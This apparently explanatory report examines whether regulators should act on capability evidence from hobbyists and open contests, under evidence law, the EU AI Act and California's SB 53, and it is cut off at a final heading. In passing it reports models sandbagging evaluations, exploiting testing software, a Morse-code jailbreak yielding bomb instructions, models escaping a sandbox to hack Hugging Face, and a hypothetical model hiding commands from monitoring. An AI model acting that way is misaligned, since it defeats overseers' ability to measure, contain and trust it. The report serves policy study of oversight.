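# Should regulators accept evidence of AI capabilities from open contests and independent hobbyists?

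## What counts as capability evidence, and what it might trigger

Several laws and company policies impose duties based on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, not only on the harm it has already done. Most of the evidence about those abilities comes from the companies that build the systems or from evaluators they choose, but anyone with an account can test a released model. Suppose a hobbyist writes to a regulator that a model already on sale can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Suppose also that a law or the company's own policy treats that ability as dangerous. The regulator could file the message, question the company, order a test, restrict the model or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true and on how much harm could come from acting on a false claim or ignoring a true one.

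Capability evidence shows what an AI system can do, not what it usually does or what harm it has caused. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for more than 30 governments and international bodies, also separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. If the hobbyist's model broke in on one attempt out of two hundred, the logs would be good evidence that it can break in, but not that it tends to.

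Existing channels for outside reports mostly serve other purposes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems that collect reports of AI problems. It distinguishes an incident, an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, from a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The hobbyist's finding has hurt nobody, so it comes closest to a hazard. Only five of the 12 systems accepted reports of hazards, and none of those five was run by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

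A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or company policy calls for extra duties or safeguards. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with such thresholds, while the EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Some thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. A single success cannot show how much uplift a system provides, because nobody has measured how the same person would have done without it.

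### Why a success proves more than a failure

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, which it rarely does at the first request. According to one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the methods include careful prompting, further training and tool use, and the aim is to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run commands, show it the results and repeat the goal if its actions stray from it.

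If a model does a task once, under conditions that others can inspect, it can do that task. If it fails, the tester may have allowed too little time, written a bad prompt or left out a necessary tool. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured one source of such failures by giving models far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than testers normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points to scores on average. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, showed a similar gain. Scores on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark barely rose, so a small budget does not always hide ability. But on 71 hacking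 exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, where the testing stopped. A tester who stopped earlier would have recorded failures on some exercises that the models could solve with more tokens.

Another reason to distrust a failure is that models can underperform during evaluations, a pattern that Bengio and colleagues report from experiments and that researchers call sandbagging. Some abilities are also found only because somebody tries an odd approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. It also concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reasons that a company's own evaluation therefore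 gives only a lower bound on what its model can do.

The main reason to take hobbyists seriously is that a single sound success by an outsider can overturn a company's finding that a model lacks an ability, although an outsider's failure does not refute a finding that the model has it.

Evidence conflicts on how much a scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software benchmark under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under another, and cites swings of nearly 48 points for single models elsewhere. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models under three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, in which the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results and the choice of model 2.7%. The scaffold mostly affected token use, with one model using twice as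 many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) offers a possible way to reconcile such results. It reports that agreement between scaffolds about which models did best ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, and that a change of scaffold could alter which tasks a model solved without changing its overall score. A regulator concerned about one dangerous task therefore cannot infer from an unchanged average that the model's performance on that task is also unchanged.

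A success can mislead too. The model may have met the answer in its training data, or found a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews evidence of both problems, including cases in which models exploited the testing software itself. The model may also have been lucky, so McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts. The human may also have done part of the work. When the same researchers told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, repeated answers added about 25 points, compared with about nine without that feedback. A hobbyist who says "wrong, try again" until the model succeeds has supplied knowledge that a criminal attempting something new might not have. A success therefore proves an ability only after someone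 has checked that the success was real and that the ability belonged to the model, or at least to the model together with a scaffold that others could also obtain.

### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

People arguing about outsiders' evidence often confuse three questions that lawyers keep separate. Admissibility is whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all, weight is how much that evidence counts, and sufficiency is whether all the evidence together is enough for a given decision.

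Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), which govern federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The drafters' notes defend this low bar with a lawyer's saying, "A brick is not a wall", and add that it avoids confusing admissibility with sufficiency. The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes adds that a court should test the wall only once all the bricks are in place. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of wasted time, confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

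These legal distinctions also work well for a regulator deciding whether to open a file. They give no reason to refuse the hobbyist's report because of who sent it. There is more reason to refuse a report that nobody can check, because reviewing it takes time and barely changes the probability that its claim is true. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. But most of the 12 reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A capability report needs more details, above all the scaffold, the prompts, the complete logs and the number of failed attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without such details, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration.

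Those details also determine how much weight the evidence deserves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that professional investigators, such as those at the AI evaluation organisation METR, should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own view without trusting the investigators' judgement. This standard suits hobbyists even better, because they have no reputation to trust, so a hobbyist's complete log may deserve more weight than a famous laboratory's summary.

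### A ladder of consequences

How much evidence is enough depends on what the regulator would do in response to a report. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 proposal on measuring uplift, recommends that regulators set thresholds for "graduated oversight", such as a mandatory review. A fuller scale of responses has five steps.

| Step | What the regulator does | Cost if the claim is false | Cost of stopping short if the claim is true |
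|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report | Records it and looks for similar ones | A little staff time | Nobody notices when a fifth person reports the same ability |
| Inquire | Asks the company what its own tests found | Days of work for the company | Decisive results may stay in the company's files |
| Order a formal test | Has qualified testers try to repeat the finding | Weeks of expert work and computing | A real danger stays unconfirmed |
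| Impose a temporary measure | Limits the model or an ability for a fixed period | Users lose a lawful service and the company loses sales | People can misuse the ability while testing goes on |
| Impose a lasting duty | Requires permanent safeguards or restrictions | Large costs that are hard to reverse | The ability stays in use without safeguards |

Each step needs its own standard of proof because the losses from wrongly taking it or wrongly omitting it differ. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *C* the loss from taking the step if the claim is false, and *L* the extra loss from not taking it if the claim is true. Taking the step has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a needless formal test would lose 1 unit and a missed danger 19, the chance must exceed 5% to justify the test.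 If imposing a needless lasting duty would do four times as much damage as failing to impose a needed one, the chance must exceed 80%. People who disagree about outsiders' evidence often disagree about *L*. Someone who fears a catastrophe will accept weak evidence for almost any step, while someone who expects modest harm will want near certainty before taking steps with a high *C*.

Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A ladder of responses eases this dilemma because the less burdensome steps produce the evidence that the more burdensome ones require, so a regulator can begin before the case is proven. The dilemma remains when harm could occur before test results are available.

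### Updating on a report

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how far one report should move a regulator. Before any report arrives, the regulator puts the chance that the model has the dangerous ability at 5%. If the model has it, a report like the hobbyist's would appear 80% of the time. If it doesn't, honest error or a flawed test would still produce such a report 10% of the time.

In 1,000 such situations, the ability would be real in 50, and 40 of those would produce a report. Of the 950 where it was not real, 95 would also produce one. So 40 of the 135 reports, or about 30%, would be true. A single report therefore raises the chance that the ability is real from 5% to about 30%, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true. That is ample reason for an inquiry and, under the costs assumed above, for a formal test. A lasting duty imposed on this evidence would be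 a mistake about seven times in ten.

Now an independent tester tries to replicate each report, which means repeating the test and getting the same result. Assume that this succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. Then 36 of the 40 true reports and about two of the 95 false ones are replicated. For a replicated report, the chance that the claim is true rises to about 95%.

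A failed replication would lower the chance that the ability is real from 30% to about 4%, but only if the tester could reproduce a real ability nine times in ten. A tester with a small budget or a poor scaffold might manage only four in ten, and then a failure would leave the chance at about 20%. A company that tries briefly to repeat a hobbyist's result and fails has therefore not ruled it out. The 2% figure also assumes that the second tester does not share the first one's mistake, so it does not apply to a friend who runs the same faulty code on the same machine.

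### Many testers, many mistakes

False reports become more likely when many people test a model. If 1,000 people test for the same dangerous ability and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting it in good faith, about ten false reports are expected even if the model lacks the ability. The chance of no false reports is about four in 100,000. A regulator who hears that "somebody has found" the ability therefore learns almost nothing, because somebody would almost certainly have reported it either way.

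Medical research met this problem long ago. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the chance that a claim is true when at least one of *n* independent teams reports a positive result:

*R*(1 − β^*n*) / (*R* + 1 − (1 − α)^*n* − *R*β^*n*)

Here *R* is the prior odds that the claim is true, α is the chance that a team finds an effect that doesn't exist, and β is the chance that it misses one that does. With the figures from the hobbyist's case (*R* = 1/19, α = 0.1, β = 0.2), a claim backed by a single tester's positive result has a 30% chance of being true, as before. If ten people tested and the regulator knows only that at least one reported success, the chance is about 7.5%.

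A positive result is much more likely to be true when several testers obtain it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cover such cases. On the same figures, the probability that the result is true is about 43% if at least three of ten testers obtain it, and about 97% if at least five do. Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that their calculation leaves out selective reporting, which can cancel this gain.

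Counting successes against failures suits capability claims less well than medical ones, however, because skill at elicitation varies, and one expert may succeed where 990 people fail. Regulators would do better to replicate each claim. If ten reports are false and a replication wrongly passes 2% of false reports, the regulator should expect an average of 0.2 to pass. A second independent replication cuts that to 0.004. It also helps to know how many people tried. The organiser of an open contest, a competition that anyone may enter under public rules and scoring, can count the entries, but nobody can count the hobbyists who tried something at home and gave up.

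### The case for outsiders, and the case against

The case for outsiders rests on their numbers, variety and independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might regulate advanced AI, notes that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company hires. They bring languages, trades and ways of thinking that a company's staff may lack, which matters when an ability appears only under an unusual approach; one open hacking contest has already raised estimates of what AI can do. They also have no contract with the developer to protect. The same report warns that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, which exposes testers to bans or legal action. Rules that deter honest testers but not criminals leave regulators knowing less about what AI can do than criminals know. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers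 and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for such research.

However, outsiders make mistakes, and those who report results are not a fair sample of those who tried. Some want attention, some sell security products, and some oppose the company or AI in general. Under Ioannidis's method for bias, if one in ten of the tests that should have come out negative were reported as positive, the hobbyist's report would raise the chance to about 19%, not 30%. Outsiders also have limited access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them, never achieved more than partial independence. Outsiders usually cannot see inside a model or test the stronger versions that companies keep for internal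 use, and a developer can withdraw their access. These limits on access mostly cause outsiders to miss abilities and seldom to report ones that don't exist, so they are a better reason to discount an outsider's failure to find an ability than a reported success.

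## The EU's alert procedure for general-purpose AI

If the hobbyist sent the report to Brussels, the regulator there would have strong powers to check it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into products such as chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties against providers, the companies that put the models on the market. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that lets the Commission use its powers to assess a model. Members of the public cannot issue one, so the hobbyist would have to persuade the panel or the office to take up the finding.

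### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The finding could have different effects depending on whether the model is already classed as a model "with systemic risk", the class with the strictest duties. Systemic risk roughly means a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

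Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or passing score, but it presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

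When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex lists the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and capability evaluations, its reach among businesses in the EU, and its number of registered users. Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure ability directly. The annex does not restrict who may run them, so an outsider's test could count.

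The effect of the hobbyist's finding would therefore depend on how much computation was used to train the model. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is almost certainly in the class already, so evidence that it can break into a well-defended network would not change its status, but might show that the provider had underestimated a risk it was supposed to assess. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, is not presumed to be in the class. The same evidence could help to show that it belongs there, though one skill would address only part of the Annex XIII criteria.

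The small-model case matters more as the threshold ages. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and gives algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. Such improvements let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models would leave more models whose danger only a test could reveal.

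### Getting the evidence to Brussels

The AI Office has three reporting channels, and the hobbyist's finding fits none of them well.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, except breaches of the rules for models | No |
| Downstream complaints channel | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model | Alleged breaches of the rules for models | No |
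| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations of the Act | Yes |

Anyone may use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but the Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. This exclusion covers the breach closest to the hobbyist's finding. A dangerous ability is not in itself a breach of the Act, but the provider's failure to evaluate the model properly or to reduce its risks would breach Article 55.

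Complaints about Articles 53 to 55 go through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complainants must explain why they qualify as downstream providers, which means having an AI system built on the model. A small company whose app writes advertisements can therefore complain that the model's provider neglected the risk of hacking. A hobbyist who had released an app might also qualify, but one who had only tested the model at home probably would not, even with logs of a successful break-in.

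Even a hobbyist who qualified might hesitate to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, under the channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a file. The company named in the complaint can also see the file when it defends itself, so someone who depends on that company for access to the model has a reason not to complain. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers anonymity only to people with a professional connection to a provider, which excludes most outsiders.

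The Commission can still use the evidence even though there is no suitable form for submitting it. Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model if it "becomes aware" that the model poses systemic risks of which it has not been notified. The article does not limit how the Commission may learn this, so an email, blog post or news story would be enough. Article 89, in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a compliance company's copy of the Act, also lets the AI Office take the steps it needs to monitor providers, including checking whether they follow approved codes of practice. Most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their duties on systemic risk, so an outsider's evidence that a signatory overlooked a model's ability could help the Office assess whether the signatory is following the code.

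Hobbyists have no right to have their findings considered. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, requires market surveillance authorities to take complaints about infringements into account, but no similar duty covers unsolicited reports about what a model can do. For such reports, the EU also has no equivalent of California's public reporting portal.

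### From a report to an alert

The scientific panel offers a more promising route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative and lets the panel hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence. The chair may ask for a hearing if at least three members request one, and the European Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. The Commission also lists all 60 panel members publicly, so the hobbyist could write to one of them. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Most work in universities, and none may be an employee of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

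Suppose a panel member finds the logs convincing. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm, that the provider has broken a rule or that a second tester has replicated the result.

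The alert must at least give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts, explain why the panel is raising them, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. Under Article 90, this expressly includes information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so the panel could include the hobbyist's logs. The logs would supply the facts, but the panel would have to explain why a break-in on one test network amounts to a concrete risk for the EU. It might compare the test network with real ones and consider whether criminals could obtain the same scaffold.

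The panel can issue the alert only if at least a simple majority of its members vote for it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The Commission justifies this requirement by citing the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. The regulation also expects the panel's rules to provide for a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection normally count as agreeing. If the panel may use that procedure for alerts, a majority would be much easier to reach.

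A careful member would want to see the company's own test results before voting. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider with the support of only a third of its members (20). But the request must come from a rapporteur, a member whom the officials have appointed to lead a task. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse. The regulation does not specify who could make the request if members had begun an alert on their own initiative and had no appointed rapporteur.

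The payment rules also discourage such alerts. The regulation provides for payment only when a member serves as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, so a member who checks an outsider's logs without such a request is unpaid.

### What the Commission may do with an alert

An alert requires a decision, but not necessarily an investigation. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Under Regulation 2025/454, the AI Office must process an alert within two weeks and either launch a measure or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the start. The office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's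 request for company information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

If the office goes ahead, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The office's mildest option is to hold technical discussions with the provider, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in a published answer about its enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

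The hobbyist's report most needs a formal evaluation, which Article 92 allows on either of two grounds. The office may test whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has collected is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk. The second ground would not yet apply to the model trained with half the threshold amount of computation. The office would have to either request information before evaluating the provider's compliance or designate the model as systemic-risk before investigating its risks.

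Evaluators could have far more access to a model than outsiders do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can set minimum speeds so that testing does not stall. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logs that could reveal what the testers are doing.

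This access makes a failed replication more informative. If the ability were real, evaluators with this access and enough computing power would probably reproduce the hobbyist's result, so their failure would give the Commission good grounds for closing the case.

The Commission is unlikely to choose an independent hobbyist as an evaluator. It can select evaluators through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It checks their dealings with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and they must have, or have access to, suitable information security. A hobbyist would often pass the first check more easily than a professional evaluator, but few people working alone could protect a leading company's model weights.

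The Commission can also act before it has finished investigating. The 2026 regulation permits interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, which means that it appears to have done so on first examination. Proof of a dangerous ability would therefore not be enough without evidence of a breach, such as a missing risk assessment.

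Designation imposes the lasting duties most closely tied to capability. If the Commission put the smaller model in the systemic-risk class, its provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The provider could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new and detailed reasons. Article 52 links designation to alerts about a concrete risk, although Article 90 has a separate category for alerts about classification. This mismatch should make little practical difference, because the Commission may designate a model without any alert.

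### What had happened by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have received a qualified alert by early December 2026. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before its full enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could have issued an alert for ten of those twelve months.

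The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects, and mentions no alert. This is good evidence, but not proof, that there had been none. Regulation 2025/454 requires the panel's secretariat to publish several kinds of document, including opinions and recommendations, but does not mention alerts by name.

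The first real test of the Commission's powers began when a company disclosed its own incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about every case in which their models had breached containment, any effect on the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

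This case is weak evidence about how the office would treat an outsider's capability finding. Real organisations had been hacked, and OpenAI had reported its own incident, so the office did not have to decide whether to believe an outsider. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. That question would not arise for the hobbyist, who tested a model already on sale.

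The case shows a quicker way for the panel to influence an inquiry. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The Commission's account of this work mentions no alert. If the office were willing, a panel member who trusted the hobbyist's logs could suggest a question about them without first winning 31 votes. The company might then have to disclose whether it had found the same ability in its own tests.

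### Who decides whether there is "reason to suspect"

Article 90 sets no probability for "reason to suspect", but in ordinary usage people can have good reason to suspect something that is probably untrue. The hobbyist's report, which has a roughly 30% chance of being correct as calculated earlier, would plausibly meet the standard if it came with complete logs. Panel members could reasonably disagree about whether the standard was met if they knew only that at least one of ten testers had reported success.

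A low standard makes sense because an unfounded alert does little harm. The AI Office spends up to two weeks considering it and can then close it without burdening the company. Drug regulators also set a low standard for their first step, the signal, which justifies checking a possible link between a drug and a harm before anyone has shown that the drug caused it. Later steps under the AI Act can require stronger evidence because the Commission decides on each one separately.

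The majority vote is harder to justify by the consequences of a false alarm. It protects the office from having to handle many poor reports, and it stops one enthusiastic member from committing the whole panel. But 31 experts must agree before the office has to spend two weeks on a question, although the office can open the same inquiry without consulting them. A smaller group of members could screen out careless reports, and the regulation already allows 20 members to authorise a request for a company's confidential information.

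An outsider's greater obstacle is getting the evidence read before any vote. The panel can apply the "reason to suspect" standard only to evidence its members have seen. Neither they nor the AI Office has a duty to read what a hobbyist sends about a model's abilities, so even a complete and accurate report could fail because nobody opened it.

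## California's public reporting portal and the proposed US rules

California, unlike the EU, has an official reporting form that anyone may use, including hobbyists. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from AI companies. However, the form is for "critical safety incidents", which the law defines too narrowly to include proof of a dangerous ability. Outsiders have more to gain from another part of SB 53, which makes the largest companies' own safety policies legally binding.

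### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would almost certainly be in the EU's strictest class but outside California's law.

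Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

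Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, which safeguards follow from them and how it uses outside assessors. The state sets no capability threshold of its own. If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General may sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

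The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could lawfully publish a framework that promises almost nothing. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new version, although SB 53 requires it to publicly justify a material change within 30 days. How well the law protects the public therefore depends on what each company promises.

### What happens to a report from the public

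Under SB 53, the reporting form must include four items:

1. The date of the incident.
2. The reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.
3. A short and plain statement describing it.
4. Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

These items are better suited to reporting an accident than a test result. They leave out details needed to judge a capability claim, such as the scaffold and the complete logs. The office could still ask for those details, because the statute sets only a minimum.

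Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's page for the portal, invites both developers and members of the public to file reports confidentially. Under SB 53, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public, so it does not have to read a report from a Californian hobbyist. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office has no deadline for answering a member of the public.

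Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Secrecy is reasonable because a report might contain instructions for an attack. But it also prevents five people who find the same AI capability from learning of one another through the portal, so only the office could notice the pattern.

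### Does a dangerous ability count as an incident?

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Even if the hobbyist's model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, the finding counts as an incident only if it fits one of them.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does the hobbyist's test break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No. Nobody touched the weights and nobody was hurt |
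| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The harm itself | No. The network existed only for the test |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No. The model did what the hobbyist asked |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must show materially increased catastrophic risk | No. The model did not deceive its developer |

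Proof that a model can do something dangerous is therefore not a reportable incident if no harm, loss of control or deception has occurred. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explanation posted on an online forum, legislators added this condition by amendment.

Outsiders have a limited opportunity to report the fourth kind. Suppose the hobbyist gives the model a routine programming job and finds in the logs that it disguised its commands to keep the developer's monitoring software from flagging them. That could qualify even if no one was injured. It would not qualify if the hobbyist had designed the test to provoke such deception, because the statute excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Such a report would describe the model's conduct, which is evidence of propensity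 as well as capability.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, described earlier, showed how much the definition leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, although its models had broken into another company using more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED attributed this partly to the exclusion for evaluations, but in the statute that exclusion applies only to the deception category. The main obstacle to a reporting duty was that the other categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none was reported. A lawyer might have argued that the deception category did apply, since OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking and not deception, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique". If a real intrusion falls outside the definition or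 at its edge, a successful break-in on a test network is unlikely to meet it.

This definition is narrower than the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting helps the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but under this definition the government may learn of those capabilities only after somebody is hurt.

SB 53 gives employees a better channel. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the harm need not have happened. An employee who found the hobbyist's logs on a company server could therefore make a protected disclosure about them. The hobbyist may also write to the Attorney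 General, but would have no such protection if the company withdrew access to the model.

The hobbyist might accomplish more by writing to the company than by using the portal. When frontier developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them. SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence would be harder to sustain if the company had ignored complete, convincing logs from the hobbyist before announcing that its model cannot breach a defended network.

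### Sorting the reports

The office must decide which reports to examine first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, advises California to treat how it sorts incident information as one of its most important early choices, because those choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The study also argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

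SB 53 sorts reports only by sender, with developers first. Sorting by content would serve the state better. Reports of injury or continuing danger should come first, whoever sends them. Claims of a dangerous ability should come next if they include enough detail for someone to repeat the test. The office could just log claims without that detail. The law's "may" leaves the office free to sort reports this way.

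Acting on a capability report would be harder. SB 53 lets the office pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it has no provision for reports that fall outside the definition of such an incident. It also gives the office no power to order a test. A convincing report might therefore go no further unless the office found another agency willing to take it up.

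### How well computing power tracks ability

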